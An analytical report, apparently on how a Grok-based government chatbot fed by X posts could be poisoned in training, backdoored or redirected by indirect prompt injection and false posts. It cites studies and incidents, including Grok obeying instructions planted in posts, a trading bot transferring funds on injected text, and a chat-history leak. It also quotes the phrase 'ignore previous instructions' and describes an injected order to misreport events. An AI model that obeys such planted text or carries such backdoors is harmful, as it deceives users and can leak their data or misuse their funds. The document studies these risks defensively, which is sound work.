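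The result is narrow, though. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or bypass its safeguards. Souly and colleagues tested the pre-trained models before any post-training. When they continued training Pythia on only clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. They also added those documents to the training data themselves, so the experiment does not show that an outsider could do so.

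### From documents to posts

If 1% of an attacker's posts on X enter training, the attacker needs to publish about 25,000 posts to get 250 included. A hundred accounts posting ten times a day could do that in 25 days.

But a post is much shorter than the study's documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens. A standard post of 280 characters holds about 70 tokens, at the usual rough rate of four characters per token. Matching the study's 420,000 poisoned tokens would therefore take about 6,000 posts in the training data. Paying users can publish much longer posts, so they would need fewer. It is unknown whether the number of texts or the number of tokens matters more when the texts are this short.

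The value of *p* for X is not public either. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated it for comments under web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from a public web crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then simulated planting comments in those sections, and 71.9% of the comments survived when software converted the pages to plain text. Of the pages carrying surviving comments, 5.5% passed the filters for language, quality and obvious junk. This puts *p* for web comments at 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

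The 3.4% doesn't apply to X, where every account can post, and dropping it raises *p* to about 4%. However, the filters in this experiment judged whole pages of mostly harmless text, while a short post might have to pass on its own. The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions.

| Assumed share of posts that enter training | Posts needed if 250 short posts are enough | Posts needed to match the study's token count |
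|---|---|---|
| 4% (web-comment estimate, open posting) | 6,300 | 150,000 |
| 1% (illustration) | 25,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.13% (full web-comment estimate) | 190,000 | 4.6 million |

Deduplication, the removal of repeated texts, could completely change the calculation. It did not affect the planted comments, probably because each was on a different page. If xAI treats every post as a separate document, deduplication could reduce 25,000 copies of one sentence to one. The attacker would then need 25,000 different wordings, which a language model can generate cheaply.

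Removals are also correlated across posts, which a fixed *p* does not account for. A classifier that recognises the trigger might delete the whole campaign, while one that misses it might let most of the posts through. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, so it would work better against a crude backdoor than against propaganda.

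### How Grok's training uses X

xAI confirms that X posts go into Grok. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European market that it issued under the name SpaceXAI, the company lists "X social media posts" among the pre-training text, which exceeds 10 trillion tokens in total. It also gives X as an example of the sites that may supply the largest share of its crawled material. X had told users by July 2024 that it might use their posts "for training and fine-tuning purposes", under a setting that was on by default, according to Dataconomy's *You can stop Grok AI using your tweets to train itself* (2024). xAI says it excludes the posts of users who opt out. An attacker would simply leave the setting on.

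The company says it filters for quality and safety, removes duplicates, and screens for illegal content with keyword rules and classifiers. It does not mention checks for deliberate poisoning or coordinated accounts, though it might keep such checks secret. An older version of xAI's *Privacy Policy* lists follower counts, views, likes and reposts, along with public posts, as data the company collects. If xAI uses those numbers to choose training text, an attacker would also have to fake popularity.

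xAI does not disclose how many posts it uses or how it samples them, so nobody outside can calculate *p*. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, from a university centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave the company zero for identifying which of its products supply the most training data.

xAI has been releasing a new model every five or six weeks, but new releases are not necessarily trained on new posts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that xAI released Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026. Grok 4.6 followed on August 12, and SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026) dates Grok 4.7 to September 21. xAI built Grok 4.6 by giving Grok 4.5 more post-training, and the only added data it names are anonymised records from the coding tool Cursor. The company also writes that the model is "continuously refined on new data" after the June 2026 cut-off, but does not say whether the new data include posts.

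The July edition of SpaceXAI's summary already gave June as the latest date for Grok 4.5's data. At the extreme, a post from the end of June could therefore have influenced a model that went on sale about a week later. Most of the posts used in pre-training must be older, because training on more than 10 trillion tokens takes a long time.

The total delay before a malicious post can affect an installed model is the wait for the next data collection, plus the training time, plus the wait until someone installs the new version. A post waits three months on average to be collected if the developer collects posts every six months, and three weeks if it collects them every six weeks. Frequent updates also give attackers feedback, because anyone can type a trigger into the public chatbot, see whether the poison has worked, and adjust the next batch of posts. Testers also have less time to examine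 each version. xAI could replace a poisoned model sooner, but this would help only if the replacement started from different weights. Grok 4.6 started from the same weights as its predecessor.

No public document states whether xAI trains the government model differently. The European summary covers the commercial product and does not mention a government version. xAI could have pre-trained a separate model without X posts, but that would have meant repeating its most expensive training run. It more likely did extra post-training on the commercial weights, which fits Stanley's word "derivatives".

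### Does later training remove the poison?

If the government model is a retrained commercial one, its safety depends partly on how well training on clean data removes earlier poisoning. Experiments have had conflicting results, and the type of poisoning seems to explain some of the difference.

Beliefs shifted by poisoned training text largely fade after fine-tuning on clean conversations. Graf and colleagues poisoned pre-training data with short question-and-answer texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of tests, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of its bias, and the largest kept less than 15%. This should discourage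 propagandists, but the test covered well-known companies about which the model had read plenty of other text. A few thousand posts might be most of what exists about an obscure village or militia.

Backdoors can be much more persistent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models, the largest with 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website.

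With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests containing the trigger. The middle-sized model did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. The backdoor therefore grew stronger with model size, while the shifted beliefs in Graf and colleagues' study grew weaker. One possible reason, which neither team tested, is that ordinary conversations don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't make the model unlearn the response.

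Hu and colleagues wrote most of their successful poison as plain statements, such as a programmer's note that a hook in a certain folder now runs a certain command. Imitation chat transcripts, the older method, succeeded only 3.2% of the time with the same trigger. A plain statement fits in a social-media post far more easily than a transcript does, and a filter is less likely to flag it.

The trigger in the strongest attack was also ordinary. It was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which would appear naturally on that company's computers, and it worked for paths the model had never seen in training. A meaningless string of symbols reached only 10.5%, and an attacker would have to get that string in front of the model somehow. On an isolated network the ordinary kind is the greater worry, because a unit's name or a place name would turn up in the users' own work. (The particular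 command Hu and colleagues planted would fail there, since it has to reach a website.)

At 0.1%, however, the attack took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. When the team used only 2,500, with the meaningless string, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The team ran this version only once. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. A similar amount of text therefore had much less effect when the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive post-training.

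*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports a clear case in which clean training worked. Researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made models answer harmful requests after the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 examples of refusals, or 90 examples, made it work more than 90% of the time. A round of clean preference training then disabled it. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, but their backdoor barely changed, from 92.0% to 91.3%. Training on that collection rewards models for refusing harmful requests, which directly counters a backdoor that unlocks them, but the collection has little to do with computer commands. If that explains the difference, clean training removes only the poison that its subject matter covers, and a developer who does not know what the attacker planted cannot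 choose the right subject matter.

### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

Ordinary tests are a poor way to detect a poisoned model, so an inspector has to search for the backdoor itself. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on general benchmarks, and they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples when the request lacked the trigger.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that can look for a hidden trigger without knowing what it is, but needs the model's files. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message and samples what the model writes next under 510 different settings. It then searches the output for recurring fragments,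 using a technique biologists apply to DNA, and tests each fragment as a possible trigger. When a fragment is a real trigger, its tokens attend mainly to one another, the rest of the prompt attends little to them, and the model's output becomes unusually predictable.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion weights. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

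These results are good, but X poses a different problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, when a model sees relatively few examples and memorises them easily. A few hundred posts among trillions of tokens may not show up in 510 samples. The scanner also looks for a recurring string, but an ordinary trigger, such as any path containing a company's name, has no single string to find.

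Another method gives vaguer clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports tests on a model whose backdoor trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The tool ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of the phrases set off the backdoor. An inspector would learn the trigger's general subject but still have to find the trigger itself.

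*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the broadest comparison of search methods and has the least encouraging results. It tested several methods on a range of planted backdoors, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. They tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards without any poisoning. A government inspector who found a prompt that defeated Grok's safeguards could not easily tell whether an enemy had planted the weakness.

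### How hard is a targeted attack on Grok?

There are reasons to doubt that outsiders could easily do this. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any poisoned document into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page "could always simply make the webpage bigger". The poison must also survive post-training. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to plant the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. Grok 4.5's training text is at least 38 times as large as the biggest dataset in the 250-document study, and no published experiment has poisoned a commercial model of that size through public posts. A spy who wants Grok to misjudge one kind of intelligence report needs a much subtler effect than making it output gibberish, and cannot see xAI's filters or the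 government's additional training.

Some of these obstacles are lower on X than elsewhere. An attacker who targets the open web has to guess which pages a developer will collect, whereas xAI names X as a source. The attacker can also check the results by using the public chatbot. A state can run thousands of accounts for years and needs only one campaign to get past the developer's filters. The developer benefits from moving second only if it knows what to look for, which current detection methods often cannot reveal.

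On this evidence, planting a simple backdoor in a commercial Grok model through X looks feasible for a well-resourced attacker, but far from assured. Steering the classified version's judgement on a chosen subject looks much harder, and nobody has publicly shown that it can be done. The anonymous reviewers' claim that Grok is unusually easy to poison would change this estimate only if they had tested training data, and it is unclear from the public account whether they did. The most useful missing number is *p*, which xAI could measure by publishing a few thousand harmless marked posts from ordinary accounts and counting how many reach the next training set.

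## Can a post give the model instructions?

An attacker can write instructions in a post, and they can work within seconds once a search brings the post into the model's context. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, requires no access to the model or to the user's account. Poisoning a model through its training data takes months, and the attacker can't see the filters.

### How a post becomes an order

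Suppose an officer asks a chatbot with live search what happened at a port this morning. The search returns ten posts describing smoke near the north gate, but one ends with a sentence telling AI assistants to report that the port is working normally and to leave out other accounts. All ten posts enter the model's context along with the officer's question. The officer gets an accurate summary if the model treats that sentence as part of the post, but if the model follows it as an instruction, the officer reads that the port is working normally and won't see the post containing the instruction without opening the sources.

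Whether the model follows an instruction in a post depends on tendencies it learned in training. Post-training rewards the model for doing what requests ask, so it is more likely to obey a sentence phrased as a request, wherever that sentence appears in the context. Developers counter this by putting markers around retrieved text and training the model to discount instructions inside them. Because the markers are only more tokens in the same sequence, they make obedience less likely but don't rule it out.

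In *IPI-proxy*, Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) credit Greshake and colleagues (2023) with naming this attack and demonstrating it on working products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Chen and colleagues also point out that a list of approved websites does not stop the attack, since any page on an approved site that accepts text from outsiders can contain instructions. X consists almost entirely of such text, so an agency that approves X as a source lets in text from every account on it.

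Databases have a similar problem, called SQL injection. Suppose a website asks for a surname and pastes the answer into a command written in SQL, the language most databases use. If an attacker types part of a command instead of a surname, the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the value for the blank separately. The database parses the command before it processes the value, so nothing typed into the blank can become a command.

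*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be cured the way SQL injection was. A database treats commands and data differently, and the cure for SQL injection enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so there is no difference to enforce. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view, operators of a language model can only make the trick rarer and limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

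The argument persuasively explains why injections can work, but not how often they do. A boundary that is only probabilistic could still be adequate for many purposes if it very rarely failed.

### Injections on the open web

People are already planting instructions for AI systems on ordinary websites. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, and found 27,860 candidates. Many were harmless, such as those in tutorials about prompt injection. After grouping the candidates and checking them by hand, the team confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million.

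Website operators had put most of the injections on their own sites. Only 220 of the 12,075 came from users writing in forums, blog comments or social media, the closest match to a post on X. That number is a poor guide to how common injections are on X, because Common Crawl captures social-media feeds poorly. The phrase search also misses injections that are disguised, written in other languages or worded in a new way, so its count is a minimum. Activity may have grown since the study, as Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found malicious injections in Common Crawl rising 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

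To study what the injections were for, the team added about 3,300 more from two services that scan internet-connected machines. Of the resulting 15,387, more than half (8,894) were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce junk. One was an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. 4,093 were meant to stop AI companies from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for instance by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a certain phrase. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Some injections had several aims, so the categories overlap.

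The 1,521 injections meant to improve somebody's reputation most resemble an influence operation. Some told models to write only positive reviews or to rank one job candidate first. Others told models to treat a page as the authoritative source on its subject and trust no other, an instruction a propagandist could use almost unchanged.

The team then tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received the HTML code, and 0.2% when they received the server's full raw response. Most of the injections were in places that human visitors never see, such as code comments or white text on a white background. The HTML code shows that the text was hidden, a clue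 that is lost in plain text. The 0.2% figure makes the models look more resistant than they were, because about a quarter of the raw-response trials failed outright, mostly when the input was too long.

In plain text, the smallest models followed the injected instructions 8% of the time, and the groups of larger models did so between 2.4% and 3.4% of the time. Commercial models such as GPT-5.4 flagged the injection in a quarter of their trials across all formats. In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

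A serious attacker would probably achieve higher rates than these. Most of the injections were stock phrases (54 templates accounted for 95% of them), and nobody had tuned them to a particular model or question. The test also covered only one task, and no model had tools it could misuse.

### Orders sent through X

In public demonstrations, Grok has followed instructions in X posts. *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a late 2024 test in which Rehberger asked Grok to analyse another user's post. The post contained instructions, and Grok followed them instead of summarising it. Grok also followed instructions written in invisible characters, so a person checking the post would have seen nothing unusual.

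One of Rehberger's tests, which is especially relevant to military users, showed that an injection can target a single person. xAI had begun adding each user's name, X handle and country to Grok's system prompt. Rehberger wrote a PDF about Einstein with false facts meant for one named reader. Grok told that reader that Einstein was born in Seattle and told another, correctly, that he was born in Ulm. If a government chatbot's system prompt included the user's unit or role, an attacker could target people by those details, and an inspector who tested the document from a different account would find nothing wrong. xAI closed all of Rehberger's reports as "Informational", although it seems to have limited one of the data leaks soon after the reports became public.

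In those tests the user pointed Grok at the malicious material. By February 2025 an attacker could rely on Grok's search to find it. Willison (2025), in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, describes a post by Fabian Stelzer that combined an invented word with an instruction to write a haiku praising an AI product. When Willison typed the invented word into Grok, the search found the post and Grok wrote the haiku. This demonstration posed little threat because nobody would type an invented word by accident. An attacker targeting analysts would use a term they were likely to search for, such as the name of a small town or a militia commander, but the malicious post would then have to compete with genuine posts about it.

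The costliest known case involved two AI systems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes how, on May 4, 2026, an X user reportedly asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it to Bankrbot, an automated trading bot. The decoded message ordered a transfer of 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB, which Bankrbot made. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, and some of the money was later returned. The attack was only partly indirect because the user addressed Grok openly, but Bankrbot received its order in text that Grok had written and treated that as sufficient authority. If one government agent accepts another's output in the same way, a malicious post only has to work on the weaker of the two.

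Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) describes a more recent flaw, found by researchers at the security company Adversa AI. If a user asked Grok to summarise a malicious web page, the attacker could obtain the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and chat history, without the user clicking anything or seeing a warning. xAI learned of the flaw in June 2026. According to Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft*, the attack still worked on August 19, and the researchers withheld the full details because xAI had not acted. Adversa blames the software that connects Grok to its tools more than the model. The researchers used a web page rather than a post, but anyone can put a link to such a page in a post.

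A slanted answer may be harder to notice than a haiku or missing money. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that used GPT-5 to help people choose between products. They let one supplier add instructions to its own product material, telling the assistant to keep the product in focus, connect it to whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The supplier knew nothing about the user and did not change any product facts. Even so, the share of users who accepted the product rose by 77.4 percentage points on average in one test environment, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in two others.

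The users were language models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. But the assistant's advice could stay relevant and accurate while serving the supplier's interests. An intelligence summary could be biased in the same way if a post caused the model to lead with one side's account. Fact-checking might not catch the bias, because every sentence could be true.

### Measured attack rates

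AI companies have started to publish success rates for prompt injection, but the figures are hard to compare. xAI uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which the material an agent reads contains instructions meant to divert it to a malicious task, such as sending an email or leaking private data (*Grok 4 Model Card*, 2025). The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, reported that attacks succeeded 5% of the time when the model reasoned before answering and 1% when it did not. Five months later, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 33%.

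xAI doesn't explain the jump. It may have used stronger attacks, or the model may have become easier to hijack. Another result in the same document makes the second explanation plausible. Grok 4.20 went along with misuse more often than earlier versions when the system prompt encouraged it, and xAI describes this as a side effect of better instruction-following. A model trained to follow instructions more faithfully could also follow the wrong person's more faithfully, though xAI does not draw that connection.

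The 33% figure from April seems to be the latest public one for Grok. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, lists only jailbreaks in its section on robustness. A jailbreak test measures whether users can get the model to break its own rules, not whether the model follows instructions in a post it reads.

Anthropic's Claude models have more detailed results, partly because the security firm Gray Swan tests them with repeated attack attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on the model, released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time and that the success rate rose steeply with more attempts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%. VentureBeat covered the results for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based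 prompt injection* covers Opus 5.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | AgentDojo | Not stated | 5% with reasoning, 1% without | xAI |
| Grok 4.20 | AgentDojo | Not stated | 33% | xAI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding tasks | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
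| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |

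Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on the job the model was doing, so a buyer can't assume that a rate published for one set-up will hold in another.

The newest Claude models in the table are much harder to hijack. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, and Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external injection test. These results weaken, but don't refute, the most pessimistic reading of David C's argument. Developers are evidently getting better at teaching models a boundary that the design doesn't provide. But if each of the 129 scenarios counts as one independent trial, attacks with a true success rate of about 2.3% would still fail in all of them one time in twenty. Some of the protection also comes from Anthropic's software around the model, which a government platform might not use.

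This progress may not apply to Grok. Grok was far behind in the most recent public results, but those came from a different test and a version xAI has since replaced. There is no public information on which version the Grok Gov Model is based on or how it would score.

### Why repeated attempts matter

A feed gives an attacker many chances. Let *p* now stand for the probability that one attempt succeeds. If *n* attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

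1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. For an even chance, an attacker needs 69 attempts at a 1% success rate, 18 at the 3.9% that Khodayari and colleagues measured on plain text, and two at Grok 4.20's 33%.

Real attempts are not independent, as the figures for Opus 4.5 show. A 4.7% success rate at one attempt would imply 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. (It is a coincidence that the measured 63% matches the example above.)

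Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over easy and hard targets. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half. The average is 1%, but a hundred attempts on one randomly chosen target have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%. The same would apply to a hundred copies of one post on X. If one copy fails, the next probably will too, because the same model is reading the same words. In the extreme case where all the attempts succeed or fail together, a hundred have the same 1% chance of success as one.

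Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts better. They can practise on the public version of Grok until a wording works, then post only that one. The formula therefore gives only a rough estimate, which could be too high or too low.

A post has to be retrieved before it can do anything. If *r* is the chance that a search puts a given post in front of the model, and *s* is the chance that the model then obeys it, each attempt succeeds with probability

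*p* = *r* × *s*.

If *s* is 2% and the search picks one in a thousand posts about a major news event, a hundred malicious posts would have only about a 0.2% chance of at least one success. For a village that hardly anyone mentions, the search might return the attacker's post every time. A hundred questions about the village would then give the attacker about an 87% chance of at least one success, still assuming independence. In this example, the attack is more likely to succeed on obscure subjects, where an intelligence analyst also has the fewest other sources to check against.

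An attacker's chance of success depends on how many times the model reads a malicious post, not on how many posts the attacker publishes. Each search returns a limited number of results, but every user who asks about the same event gives the attack another chance to work. One success may achieve little, however, if it affects a single answer that the user was going to ignore.

Repetition also helps the defender. In Khodayari and colleagues' experiment, commercial models flagged 25.1% of the injections. At that rate, ten independent readings would produce at least one warning 94% of the time. The warnings help only if somebody collects them and acts on them before an injection succeeds.

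### What would carry over to a classified copy of the feed

No public document shows that a classified copy of the X feed exists, so any account of how injections would work in one is inference. The basic mechanism would be the same, because a model that searches a local archive reads the posts in its context just as it would after a live search. An instruction in plain English can also pass a filter built to stop malware and malformed files.

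The copy would probably make some injections easier for the model to follow. A collector that reduces each post to an author, a time and a text field would remove the HTML tricks that Khodayari and colleagues found on websites, but injections in X posts don't depend on those. It would also deliver everything as plain text, the format in which the models in their study followed injected instructions most often. Invisible characters would remain unless the collector removed them, which is simple to do.

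Retrieval would change more. The local archive would have its own search software, so tricks for climbing X's rankings might not work, and the attacker could not run test queries against it. But injections would last longer. If the archive doesn't process deletions from X, the chatbot could keep reading a malicious post for months, each time somebody searched for its subject. If the chatbot also has a long-term memory, reading the post once might be enough to affect later sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one malicious document can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later.

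The attacker would also get no reply through a one-way link, and would have to hope that wording tuned on the public model also works on the government's version. Published attack rates are therefore a poor guide to the risk and could be too high or too low. They come from attackers who could see their results, and from models and safeguards that may differ greatly from the Pentagon's.

The August data leak would not happen the same way on a properly isolated network, because the stolen chat history left in a web request, which could not get outside such a network. An instruction that only changes what the chatbot tells its user could still work, because it doesn't require an outgoing request.

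## Can false posts mislead the model without hidden instructions?

An attacker can mislead a chatbot by posting an ordinary false report. A search returns the post, the model treats it as evidence, and the user reads the false claim in the answer. The post contains no command, so training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text doesn't help. Even a model that resisted every injected command would still use posts to learn about events, because that is the purpose of its search tool. A model can also learn false claims from posts during training, but a search puts them into an answer far sooner.

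### How a search chooses posts

A major event produces more posts than a model can read for one answer, so the search program ranks them and returns a small number. Such programs commonly weigh relevance, recency and popularity. A post counts as relevant if it shares words with the query or, in many newer systems, if its meaning is close to the query's. A simple ranking would be

score = *a* × relevance + *b* × recency + *c* × popularity,

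where the operator chooses *a*, *b* and *c*. xAI does not appear to have published the ranking Grok uses.

An attacker can raise every term. They can make the post relevant by using the words an analyst would type, such as the local spelling of a village, keep it recent by reposting it, and get likes from fake accounts. Strangers may also help for money. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* explains that X pays users according to the views, likes and shares their posts attract. X recorded its busiest days ever on March 1 and 2, 2026, just after the Iran war began, and many of its users were seeing fake or misleading posts from people hoping to profit.

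No term in the formula measures whether a post is true. Rewarding recency can even favor false posts, because checking a claim takes longer than making one up.

### Copies that look like confirmation

A model that reads five posts making the same claim will probably treat the claim as better supported than if it had read one. That is sensible if the posts are independent. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and each post is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. After *n* independent posts,

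new odds = old odds × 3^*n*.

Five independent posts raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If four of the posts copy the fifth, they add no evidence and the probability is 25%. If one operator wrote all five and would have written them whether or not the claim was true, the probability stays at 10%. The text of the posts could be the same in all three cases.

Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, manufactures this kind of agreement. According to Microsoft researchers cited by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, a fake whistleblower or journalist first releases a video on a channel created for the purpose. Covertly managed websites then carry the story, and pro-Russian officials and influencers amplify it. Someone who later searches for the story finds a witness, several news sites and a few public figures all repeating the same fabrication. NewsGuard, a company that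 rates the reliability of news sources and tracks false claims, reports in *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* that the operation's fabricated scandals about France drew 55 million views.

### The first hour of a breaking event

False posts compete with the fewest genuine ones just after an event. Suppose 20 false posts and five genuine ones match a query about an explosion, and the search returns five of the 25 at random. On average, four of the five results will be false. By evening there might be 2,000 genuine posts, and the attacker would need 8,000 false ones to keep the same share. Real searches don't choose at random, but the number of false posts needed rises in much the same way as witnesses and reporters post more. A government that is about to launch a missile also knows when genuine posts will be scarce and can prepare false ones in advance.

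Grok had trouble with sudden news well before the Pentagon bought it. Soon after President Joe Biden dropped out of the 2024 race, Grok gave users false information about state ballot deadlines (Fernando, 2024). X changed the chatbot after the top election officials of five states complained to Elon Musk.

False corrections can also mislead the model. In October 2025, Grok spent much of a week telling users that MSNBC had passed off aerial footage from 2017 as new, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. The footage was genuine and current. Grok had cited a proposed community note, a correction that X users write and rate, but raters had not approved it. Senator Ted Cruz and others repeated the accusation. An attacker could therefore discredit a true report by submitting a false correction, even if no one approves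 it.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to the software around the language model, not the model itself. In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company wrote that outdated code had made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

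The change took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and lasted 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted posts, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI temporarily disabled the bot, removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

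Musk gave somewhat different explanations. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, PolitiFact reported. Three days later, in a post quoted by Maginative, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", which suggests a problem with the training data. These accounts are compatible, since training may have taught the model to produce extremist text, the old instructions may have told it to copy the tone around it, and users may have supplied that tone. But xAI investigated itself, so the public has only the company's account of how much each factor contributed.

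That evening, Grok called the posts an error "from an earlier model iteration". This doesn't match xAI's account, and a chatbot can't reliably identify why it produced an earlier answer.

In this episode, posts changed the attitude Grok expressed as well as the facts it stated. Many of the posts xAI blamed were already on the site, and the people who wrote them may not have had Grok in mind. The tone of an intelligence summary can convey much of its judgement. A summary can say that a crowd "gathered" or "rioted", or make a troop movement sound routine or threatening, while reporting the same number of people or vehicles. If frightened or angry posts dominate the search results, a summary might repeat their alarmed tone even if all its facts are right. No published test has measured this effect in military summaries. A slightly more alarming description of a border crossing would be harder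 to spot than Grok's praise for Hitler.

### How often Grok gets breaking news wrong

For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between June 12 and 15, 2025. A language model identified nearly 130,000 about the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation or verification. The lab closely examined Grok's answers about a few claims but did not grade all the posts, so it has no overall error rate.

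One was an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had more than 6.8 million views by X's count. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a community note appeared under the video, 31% of the replies said it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Another 3% said it showed damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute.

At that rate, two analysts asking separately would get conflicting answers about Tel Aviv roughly 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69), if their answers were independent. An analyst who asked only once would have no sign that another answer might contradict the first. Accuracy improved after the note appeared, and Grok cited it 67 times. Some replies still treated the video as real.

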